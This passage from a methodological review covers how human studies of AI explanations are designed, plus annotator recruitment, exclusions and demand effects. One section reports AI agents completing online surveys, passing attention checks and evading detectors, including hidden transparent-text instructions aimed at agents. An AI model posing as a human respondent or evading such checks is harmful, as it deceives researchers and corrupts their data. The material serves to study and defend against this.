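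Sixt and colleagues reply that they designed the data set to reproduce difficulties found in real images. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels in Two4Two, as cues to race and gender do in photographs of faces. They argue that a method that performs poorly on the abstract animals would probably also perform poorly on natural images with overlapping features. They see the animals' unfamiliarity as an advantage because nobody can guess the answers from what they already know.

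The reply is convincing when a method fails, but not when it succeeds. If a method can't reveal a planted colour bias in a clean image to people who have just passed three comprehension tests, it is unlikely to do better with messier images. But counterfactuals that work on Peekies might fail on faces, where the network has far more ways to alter an image without anyone noticing.

This failure is good evidence that the concepts tested can't convey overlapping attributes, but much weaker evidence about concepts in general. The researchers chose overlapping features partly because they are difficult for methods that highlight regions, and predicted that the concepts would do badly. Photographs, however, also contain separate parts, such as wheels and beaks, that a highlighted region can pick out. The researchers also tested only one arrangement of biases, and a more conspicuous colour bias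 might have changed the comparison.

On balance, the artificiality is worth accepting for a first test, because nobody can change one attribute in an ordinary photograph and be sure that everything else has stayed the same. The right answer would therefore be uncertain. Cost is not a major obstacle. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 in total, including preliminary studies and software, and estimate that comparing one new method with the grid would cost about £1,400.

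### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

Researchers can avoid planted biases if they settle for a simpler fact about the model. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, used ordinary photographs and asked whether explanations help people to tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and tested four methods:

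- GradCAM draws heat maps for a model that has already been trained.
- BagNet is a model that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and its heat maps show that evidence.
- ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with typical patches from its training images.
- ProtoTree makes similar comparisons one after another, as steps in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The main studies used photographs of birds and hid the names of the species, so that participants had to rely on the explanation. The last column of this table subtracts the second from the first:

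| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

Participants believed most of the predictions, including most of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already assumes. The wording of instructions can weaken or strengthen it, as a later section explains. The study can't show how much of the belief the explanations caused, because no group judged predictions without them and some participants may simply trust computers. The researchers left out such a group because the species names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

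The distinction task makes it harder for participants to agree with everything. They saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model had identified the bird correctly, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

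A second question, which of the four classes the model had predicted, helps to interpret GradCAM's fall. On the photographs that the model got wrong, participants guessed correctly 53.6% of the time. The heat maps therefore helped people somewhat to identify the model's prediction, but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was right. This need not be a fault in the heat maps, because a faithful explanation of a confident mistake may look just like one of a correct answer.

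ProtoTree scored low partly because the full model is too large for participants to take in. It has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer, so the researchers showed most of the path and asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants understood simple decision trees well enough, answering 86.5% of practice questions correctly. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06), which limits how much an explanation of the form "this patch looks like that one" can help them.

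Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one.

### Predicting what the model will do

Asking people to predict a model's output gives an equally clear right answer, because the researchers can run the model and look. The difficulty is to make sure that a correct prediction comes from the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identified four other ways to succeed or seem to succeed, and designed their test to prevent them:

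1. The explanation may give away the answer, for example by listing the model's estimated probability. Participants therefore saw explanations for some inputs and made predictions about others.
2. People may learn from the examples themselves. Participants first made predictions after seeing examples without explanations, which provided a baseline.
3. People may just give the true answer, which works whenever the model is accurate. Half of the test items were ones that the model got wrong.
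4. People may answer only the easy items. Participants had to answer all of them.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

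Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers about two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Of the five explanation methods, LIME, which lists the features that most influenced an output, raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income data (p = 0.014). A method that shows a similar training example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032), and no other improvement was clear.

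Even those two results are tentative. The paper reports 20 comparisons, and on average one of them would reach p < 0.05 even if no method helped. Participants also saw the forward test's examples twice, so some of the gain could come from the second look. The repetition is unlikely to explain the whole LIME result, because the other methods involved it too and gained between 0.3 and 5.3 points on the income data. The confidence intervals are wide, typically 9 or 10 points on either side, so several of the other methods may give useful gains that the study could not detect.

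According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), a 2018 study found that heat maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures.

Participants in Hase and Bansal's study also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The ratings did not predict whether the same person then answered correctly. For film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy in either data set.

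### Tests on language models

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and users read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in the reasoning influence later ones. They used simple arithmetic problems and two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. To find the right answers, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

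In a preregistered study, 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. They read a model's reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would begin without the influential one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but only 40% of those answers were correct. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 result is below chance, which suggests that people's intuitions about that model misled them.

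The study defines influence narrowly. In one example, the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer is a sentence about breaking the problem down step by step, not the earlier sentence that gives the figure. Removing the sentence about steps changes what the model writes next, but if the earlier figure is removed, the distance is still available in the original problem. A participant who looks for where the 60 came from will therefore choose the wrong option for a good reason. The study shows that people can't trace sentence-by-sentence influence by reading, but it leaves open whether they can learn anything else about the model from its reasoning.

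Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question, a language model's answer and a follow-up question. They asked people to predict how the model, called a "robot" in the instructions, would answer the follow-up, and not to give their own opinion. People predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer. So did language models given the same task.

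Such gains need one more control, because an explanation may help by revealing facts about the subject matter rather than about the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes a version of this control, although a language model made all the predictions. When the predictor was given a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning, its success at matching that model's answers to other questions about the same passage rose by 24.0 points. When it used the same reasoning to predict other models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit didn't depend on which model had produced the reasoning. A human study could use the same control by showing some participants an explanation from another model.

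Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a related weakness in balancing correct and incorrect outputs. A predictor that always gives the true answer scores 50% on a balanced set. But language models that were given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several data sets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the model under test. People probably share fewer of a model's mistakes, though both can misjudge an ambiguous film review. Balancing alone doesn't account for these shared mistakes, whereas Hase and Bansal's method does, because it includes a first round of predictions without explanations.

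Explanations can also make predictions worse. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their own unusual behaviour and tested the explanations on five other models. The explanations helped the weaker predictors, but they misled the stronger ones because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A human study would be needed to show whether people react like the weaker or the stronger predictors.

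### When the task changes the verdict

People rarely need to predict a model's output in practice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments on the fat content of food, how well an explanation did depended on the task. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the answers of a simulated AI, and in another, 65 people judged the food with its help. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Everyone saw two kinds of explanation, one showing similar plates of food and the other listing ingredients.

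| Measure | Predicting the AI | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | similar plates (58%) | ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | similar plates (62%) | ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | no significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | plates 40%, ingredients 41% | plates 63%, ingredients 48% |

A designer who relied on ratings from the prediction task would have wrongly predicted what users like. Accuracy on that task was equal for the two explanations, so it did not show that people would catch fewer mistakes with the ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

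Explanations helped with the decision. People judged the food correctly 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. Still, someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks gave different results because they take different amounts of mental effort. People have to study the explanations to predict what the AI will do, but they can judge a plate of food after only a glance at its recommendation. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people judged the food while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. If so, asking for a written reason after every answer, as the Two4Two study did, could have a similar effect and make an explanation look more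 useful than it would be to someone in a hurry.

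## Choosing and screening annotators

How closely people study an explanation also depends on who they are and what they already know. Researchers often call annotators naive when they mean only that the annotators aren't on the research team. A more useful definition of a naive annotator is someone who doesn't know the hypothesis (for example, that latents will outperform neurons), the method that produced the explanations, the expected answer, or any earlier version of the task.

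Annotators may know a study's hypothesis and method without knowing the expected answers. Paulo and Belrose, for example, judged their own intruder task without knowing which passage was the intruder. Hiding the expected answer is the minimum precaution, and a program can do it whoever the annotators are.

An annotator can be naive in all four ways and still be an expert in the subject. For example, an eye doctor who has never heard of StylEx is the right person to name what its edits do to a photograph of a retina. An untrained crowd worker who took part in the pilot, however, is not naive about the task.

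Small details can reveal a study's purpose to annotators. In *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021), ten researchers described their experience of such studies, and one remarked that people would behave differently if the account posting the task belonged to NASA. Annotators can tell what the researchers hope to find from a title like "Evaluating our new explanation method", but not from "Say what changes in these pictures".

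### When lay people are enough

Lay people can judge glasses, floppy ears and the colour of a bird, but some attributes require knowledge of the subject. Borowski and colleagues found no clear advantage for people with experience of image models, but that experience is different from subject knowledge. Suppose a unit in a language model responds to code that opens a file and never closes it. An annotator who can't program will see the word "open" in every example and conclude that the unit responds to that word.

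A lay pool also favours simple descriptions, including wrong ones. Suppose a unit responds only to nuthatches, and a third of the annotators know what a nuthatch looks like. Everyone agrees that "bird" fits the top images. For "nuthatch", the third who know say yes and the rest guess yes or no at random, so the correct description gets 67% and the vague one gets 100%. A method that produces vague labels would win because most of the annotators can't recognise a nuthatch.

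Showing annotators a few labelled photographs of nuthatches and similar birds would fix most of that, and so would adding a "can't tell" option and reporting those answers separately. But a practice session can't teach a skill like programming. Other claims require lay judgement. For example, an explanation meant for people whose loan applications a model has rejected should make sense to people like them, whether or not a banker approves of it.

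### Where annotators come from

Authors are free, available and good at the task, so they are useful for pilots. Colleagues are nearly as convenient, but they often know the method and can guess which explanation they are supposed to prefer. Students can be unaware of both unless their own lecturer is running the study, but they aren't necessarily more careful than strangers. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) compared undergraduates with participants from four online services and found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the undergraduates to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read.

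Data quality differs a great deal between online services. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Direct panels, which maintain their own pool of participants, produced better data than hybrid networks on nearly every measure, and hybrids did better than marketplaces that combine many suppliers. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, puts the cost per respondent who met a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces.

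Prolific, which sells access to a direct panel, funded the study and employs two of the researchers, including the lead author, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) points out. The 2023 comparison also favoured Prolific and CloudResearch, so the ranking is easier to believe than the ninefold difference in cost.

Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026. Chang, Zimmermann, Kim, Oikarinen, Wittenmayer and their colleagues recruited annotators there, so anyone who repeats their studies will have to use different people. If a replication gets a higher score, the explanations may be better, or the annotators may just be more careful. The 23% error rate in *Beyond Top Activations*, for example, applies to that study's workers and tasks, and researchers should measure it again for a new pool.

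Domain experts are scarce and expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for tasks that require their knowledge, such as naming the edits to retinal photographs and writing the guide for coding the answers.

### Recruiting and preparing people

People may give false answers to qualify for a study. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* describes a team at Vanderbilt University that tried to recruit twins online and found that most of the pairs weren't twins. A short test of a skill is safer than asking people whether they have it. For example, a study that needs people who can read Python can ask them to explain what five lines of code do, and the advertisement needn't mention that the study is looking for programmers.

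Pay affects quality as well as fairness. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues cite evidence that adequate pay improves results on tasks that take effort, and that low pay slows recruitment. Pay should cover the time a careful person needs, and annotators who answer "I see no pattern" should earn as much as those who name one. A bonus for correct answers suits forced-choice tasks, but in a naming task it encourages people to invent patterns.

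Each person should normally take part once. In *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) posted 16 versions of a text-classification task one after another, without controls, and collected 6,993 judgements from 631 workers. Some versions highlighted useful passages, some highlighted useless ones and some had no highlights. Discarding the work of returning workers would have removed 38% of the contributions, and 30% of workers took part in more than one condition. Returning workers were faster but no more accurate. Those who moved from bad highlights to good ones slowed down, possibly because they had stopped trusting the highlights.

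The crowd also changed with the time of day. Between two runs of the same condition, new workers' time per decision fell from 24 seconds to 14. Three countries supplied 48% of the judgements. A study that tests one explanation on Monday morning and another on Tuesday night therefore compares different crowds as well as different explanations. Running the conditions at the same time and assigning workers to them at random avoids this problem.

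Account numbers catch most repeat visits, but some people have several accounts. *Data Quality Hub*, a website that tracks the quality of survey platforms, lists further checks, including shared internet addresses and device fingerprints. Fingerprints still work after someone changes internet address or resets the browser. These checks can flag two honest people in one household, so it is better to investigate a match than to ban the accounts automatically.

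Practice items should use attributes that don't appear in the main study, as the Two4Two tutorials did. A comprehension test should follow. For an intruder task, the test could be five pictures of cutlery and fruit with an obvious intruder.

### Setting a pass mark for catch trials

A catch trial is an item with a known answer, which identifies people who aren't looking, or a meaningless item like the random sets in Wittenmayer and colleagues' naming task. One trial with a known answer is not enough, because a guesser passes a two-option trial half the time. Suppose a study has six of them, and that an attentive person slips on 5% of easy items:

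| Rule | Guessers who pass | Attentive people who pass |
|---|---|---|
| All six correct | 1.6% | 74% |
| At least five correct | 11% | 97% |

The strict rule removes a quarter of the people the researchers want to keep. Allowing one mistake is usually better, especially if other checks will catch some of the remaining guessers. Researchers should also test the items on people they know to be paying attention, since an item that seems obvious to its author may not be obvious to others.

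### How exclusions can create a result

Suppose 100 people see explanation A, another 100 see explanation B, and both groups then predict a model's answers. People who understand their explanation get 80% right, and people who don't understand it guess and get 50%. Ten people misunderstand A, and 40 misunderstand B.

With everyone included, A scores 77% and B scores 68%. If the researchers exclude people who "misunderstood the task", both score 80%, so the clearer explanation loses its advantage. The uneven exclusions in the Two4Two study may have caused a mild version of this problem.

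It is safest to exclude people before random assignment, when the explanation can't have affected them. If some checks have to come later, the researchers should report how many people they excluded from each condition and give the result with and without those people. Whoever judges the written answers shouldn't know which condition each answer came from.

Participants who drop out partway through cause the same problem as participants who are excluded. If a tiring explanation drives away less patient participants, those who remain in that condition are unusually patient. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to add a demanding activity to the easier condition so that both conditions lose people at a similar rate.

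Choosing the exclusion rule after seeing the data raises the chance of a false positive. A researcher could reasonably exclude people who finished in under three minutes, finished in under four, failed one catch trial, failed two, or wrote very short answers. If these five rules gave independent results, there would be a 23% chance that at least one reached p < 0.05 when the explanation made no difference. The results share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the rule in advance.

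A rule for excluding annotators can predetermine the result even if it is fixed in advance. Some labelling studies drop annotators who often disagree with the majority, which is reasonable when the answers are known to be easy but makes no sense in a naming study. In the StylEx replication, for example, people described the skin edit as "bright", "skin" or "light", and keeping only those who used the most common word would have produced perfect agreement.

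### What to report

Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 37 items, in six groups: experimental design, crowd, task, quality control, outcome and requester (the people running the study). They also examined 171 crowdsourcing experiments published at major computer science conferences between 2013 and mid-2020. On average, the papers gave about half of the applicable details. These are the shares that reported some of the items most relevant here:

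| Item | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| How workers were rewarded | 83.6% |
| Task instructions | 61.4% |
| Training | 34.1% |
| How known-answer items were chosen and scored | 29.2% |
| Pilot studies | 27.5% |
| How the study dealt with returning workers | 27.1% |
| Dates and times of the study | 14.6% |
| Dropout rate | 9.9% |

Fewer than a third of these experiments reported how many participants or answers they had excluded, so readers couldn't check most of them for the bias in the example above.

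The checklist is a good default for studies of explanations, but it needs two more items. The first is whether annotators knew the hypothesis, the method or the expected answer, since the existing item covers only whether they knew they were in an experiment. The second is whether annotators used a chatbot, which the checklist omits because it dates from 2021, before chatbots were common.

### When annotators ask a chatbot

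Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers that they attributed to language models. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond, which would push the figure up, but undetected cases would push it down. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. (Nine of the respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

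Most of the 44 had expected this, and 31 had taken precautions. Of those 31, about two thirds warned workers not to use AI, 61% used attention checks, and 32% disabled copying and pasting. Afterwards, the researchers looked for AI answers mostly by checking for suspicious style or speed. Of the 44, 57% excluded suspect answers, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% kept them with no special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting results before and after such filtering, because no method identifies AI text reliably. For the same reason, it is hard to justify refusing to pay someone only because their writing sounds artificial.

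Using AI to answer study questions appears to be common. According to Prolific's summary of work by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of participants reported using AI to help with open-ended answers, and this made the answers more alike. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that in a pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

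Chatbot use by annotators is especially harmful in a naming study because it makes answers more similar, and similarity is what the study measures. Suppose 40% of people would describe an edit as "skin tone". If a third of the annotators ask a chatbot that always answers "skin tone", the measured agreement rises to 60%. The attribute would look more recognisable than it is, and nothing about the answers would seem odd.

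Technical checks don't do much to catch copied answers. *Data Quality Hub* counts an answer as typed by hand if the page recorded at least one keystroke, no pasting, and no sudden jump of more than 50 characters. An annotator who reads "skin tone" on a phone and types it in could still pass. Asking annotators to point to the place that changed, or to explain their answer in a recorded call, would make copying harder.

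### Agents that complete the whole study

An AI agent can also complete a study on its own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of quality checks, including logic puzzles and instruction-following tests, in 6,000 trials. Passing an attention check is therefore no longer evidence that a respondent is human.

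Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than joining a panel and maintaining a believable account history. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood's demonstration of what an agent can do doesn't establish how many agents are actually taking part.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure that. They tested 12 ways of detecting AI on commercial agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. Five worked well. One examined typing rhythm and pasting, and one was Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks. Another set a task that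 is easy for a model and beyond most people. The last two hid instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person doesn't see. This is the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five:

| Source | Respondents | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| People in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
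| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's failure rate wasn't significantly different from that of people tested in person. The others had higher rates, but a failure doesn't prove that an agent answered, since a person who pastes in an answer can fail too. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* used a different detector and found agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged Mechanical Turk responses were also poor, which suggests that they came from old-fashioned scripts. Retraction Watch reports that three chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures when the researchers had them take the survey.

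Contamination on this scale can change a result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did (2.33 against 0.86). After Zhang, Walatka and colleagues removed everyone who failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant.

The tests have to stay secret to keep working. They caught all six agents built by experts who didn't know what the tests were. They never caught one agent whose designer did know, though it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to earn $1. That cost is likely to fall, so a study that relies on these tests should vary them and check them again on real people.

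### Scoring annotators without an answer key

Multiple-choice answers leave no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score for this case. It measures whether an annotator's answers agree with other people's in ways that a language model's answers don't already explain. It works like this:

1. The researchers have a language model answer the same questions, and group the questions by its answer.
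2. Within a group, they record whether annotator i agrees with another annotator, j, on the same question.
3. They subtract the agreement between i's answer to that question and j's answer to a different question in the group.
4. They average the difference over many questions and partners.

For yes-or-no questions, the score within a group is

score = P(i and j agree on the same question) − P(i and j agree on different questions)

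Suppose a model labels a large group of photographs as containing glasses, and is wrong about 30% of them. Careful annotators always notice the errors, so two of them agree on every photograph. Their answers for two different photographs match by chance 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Subtracting this from their agreement on the same photograph gives each a score of 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. An annotator who copies the model answers "glasses" every time. This matches a careful annotator's answer 70% of the time, whether they judge the same photograph or different ones, so the copier scores zero.

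Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the score on real judgements of offensive comments and chatbot answers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. On the chatbot comparisons, the score ranked a genuine worker above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the same kind of score without the language model's answers. On the offensive comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

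The method needs annotators who each answer many of the same questions, and it works best when the researchers use the same model as the annotators who copy from one. It also assumes that people notice things the model misses. If the model is right about every pair of glasses, careful annotators also score zero and can't be distinguished from copiers. The method is therefore least useful for the obvious attributes that lay annotators judge best. The models in the tests were also much weaker than current ones.

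### Which tasks need protection, and what it costs

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) ranks text-heavy tasks as the most vulnerable and supervised or identity-checked settings as less vulnerable. By that standard, free naming and written justifications need the most protection. Text-based intruder tasks are also at risk, because an annotator can paste a whole passage into a chatbot in one message. The fake data would look plausible, since Paulo and Belrose found that a model's scores rank latents much as people's do. To use a chatbot for choosing between images, an annotator must also take a screenshot, which deters some people but doesn't stop an AI agent.

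Supervision removes most of the opportunity. Its cost depends mainly on how many people one supervisor can watch at once. Suppose 30 annotators each work for half an hour at $15 an hour, for a total of $225. A supervisor paid $40 an hour adds $600 if they watch one annotator at a time, but only $60 if they watch ten. Rooms and scheduling cost extra. However, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* that careful online work isn't necessarily cheaper than testing people in person. For a naming study with 30 participants, a supervised session seems well worth the money.

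Researchers running larger studies can build a trusted panel instead. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a first study, then inviting only the people who gave good data to take part in the main one. If 300 people take a $1 screening study and half of them pass, screening costs $2 per panel member.

Panel members become less naive with each study they take part in. Those who have done three intruder tasks know what intruders tend to look like, and may have worked out which kind of explanation the laboratory is developing. The screening study should therefore use an unrelated task, and each new experiment should recruit members who haven't taken part in an earlier version.

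## Instructions that lead annotators to an answer

An instruction is leading if its wording, examples or layout push annotators towards one answer whatever the material shows. Even annotators new to a task can learn the expected answer this way. If the page is headed "Spot the glasses", nearly everyone will report glasses, including people who would otherwise have noticed nothing.

Annotators may follow such an instruction because they want to help the researchers, or because they take it as information about the pictures. Psychologists have mostly studied the wish to help.

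### The helpful participant

The classic account is Orne's (1962) *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*. Acquaintances who agreed to do the experimenter a favour and were then asked for five push-ups typically responded "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment responded "Where?" In another trial, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were told only that the experimenter would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. People kept going for hours even when instructed on a card to tear up every sheet they finished. Afterwards they explained the task as a test of endurance or something similar.

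These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group. Orne concluded that participants want an experiment to succeed, so they try to work out its hypothesis and behave in a way that supports it. He called the cues they use demand characteristics, which include rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Researchers now call the resulting change in behaviour a demand effect. Orne suspected that cues work best when they aren't obvious, because people who fully recognise what the researcher expects may overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

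### How large demand effects are

Researchers can measure the effect by revealing a hypothesis on purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) did this with about 19,000 online participants and 11 standard tasks from behavioural economics, such as sharing money with a stranger. Some participants read that the researchers expected people who received these instructions to give (or work, or invest) more than they normally would, while others read that the researchers expected less. If ordinary instructions influence people less than these messages do, the behaviour of the two groups gives upper and lower limits on what people would do without any such influence.

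The gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations and was not significant in most tasks. A blunter message, which began "You will do us a favor if you", widened it to 0.6 standard deviations on average and to 1.06 in the most sensitive task.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents, and told some of them the hypothesis. One hypothesis was that people prefer news from an outlet friendly to their party. The quantity of interest was the change in the experiment's result:

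demand effect = (treatment − control, hypothesis revealed) − (treatment − control, hypothesis not revealed)

Telling respondents the hypothesis did not detectably change their answers, but offering them $0.25 for answers that supported it sometimes did. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by 5 points, a borderline result, in another. It had no detectable effect on respondents from a survey company.

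Many respondents had not taken in the hypothesis. In the first two surveys, stating it raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 10 to 22 points. Mummolo and Peterson see this inattention as one reason why demand effects are rare. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses the possibility that the surveys avoid demand effects only because so few people read them properly. If one respondent in five learns the hypothesis, an average effect of 2 points, too small to detect in most studies, could be a 10-point effect among those who learned it.

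Later work mostly agrees that demand effects are small. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) acted as an ill-intentioned researcher might, pushing the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. They found no evidence that this removed or reversed any of four classic results, whether participants came from a laboratory, Prolific or Mechanical Turk. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports preregistered tests on 2,254 people. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews such evidence and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

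Demand effects vary widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.46 to 0.89. A researcher therefore can't assume that the demand effect in a particular task is small, or even that it favours the hypothesis.

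### Why annotation studies have less protection

These results are reassuring about opinion surveys and economic games, but annotation tasks differ from them in three ways that matter.

A leading instruction can sway annotators even if they have no wish to please the researchers. Someone deciding how much money to give away already has a preference, and learning what the researchers expect gives them no reason to change it. But an annotator searching a blurry picture for an unknown pattern has much less to go on, so if the instructions mention glasses, they can reasonably look for glasses and interpret a dark smudge as a frame. The experiments above mostly measured compliance, so they probably underestimate the effect of a hint when the material is ambiguous.

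Annotation studies also use catch trials and comprehension tests to exclude inattentive people. The annotators who remain have read the instructions closely, so they are the most likely to pick up any hints the instructions contain about the expected answer.

Finally, survey experiments report differences between two conditions, so pressure that affects both equally cancels out. Many annotation studies report a single figure, such as the share of people who named the expected attribute, and that figure includes the full effect of the pressure.

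The measured sizes are a rough guide to how much compliance alone could affect a comparison between explanations. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, a hint about the researchers' expectations might shift them by 0.13 points and an open request for help by 0.6. In La Rosa and Gilpin's study, the two methods differed by 0.51 points on alignment and 0.05 on level of detail. A hint could account for the smaller difference, but the larger one would require something closer to an open request.

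### Annotators copy the examples

Instructions can also lead through their examples, as Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, showed for 14 data sets that test language understanding. Crowd workers had written the questions in these data sets after reading instructions with a handful of sample questions. For each data set, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the samples and counted how often it appeared in what the workers wrote. These are some of the results:

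| Data set | Pattern | Samples in the instructions | Questions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (how long events last) | "How long is…" | 100% | 87.6% |
| CLARIQ (clarifying a request) | "Are you…", "Would you…", "Do you…" | 72.2% | 89% |
| QUOREF (what a word refers to) | "What is the name…" | 36.4% | 60% |
| HybridQA (text and tables) | "Which is…" | 29.4% | 15.1% |

On average, 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the questions that workers wrote followed the main pattern. In five data sets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the samples. Those five had relatively many samples, so adding more samples doesn't necessarily help.

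A pattern could also be common because it suits the task, as "How long" suits questions about duration. But when the researchers collected questions for MC-TACO and QUOREF using instructions without samples, the patterns became much less frequent. This is good evidence that the samples caused much of the repetition.

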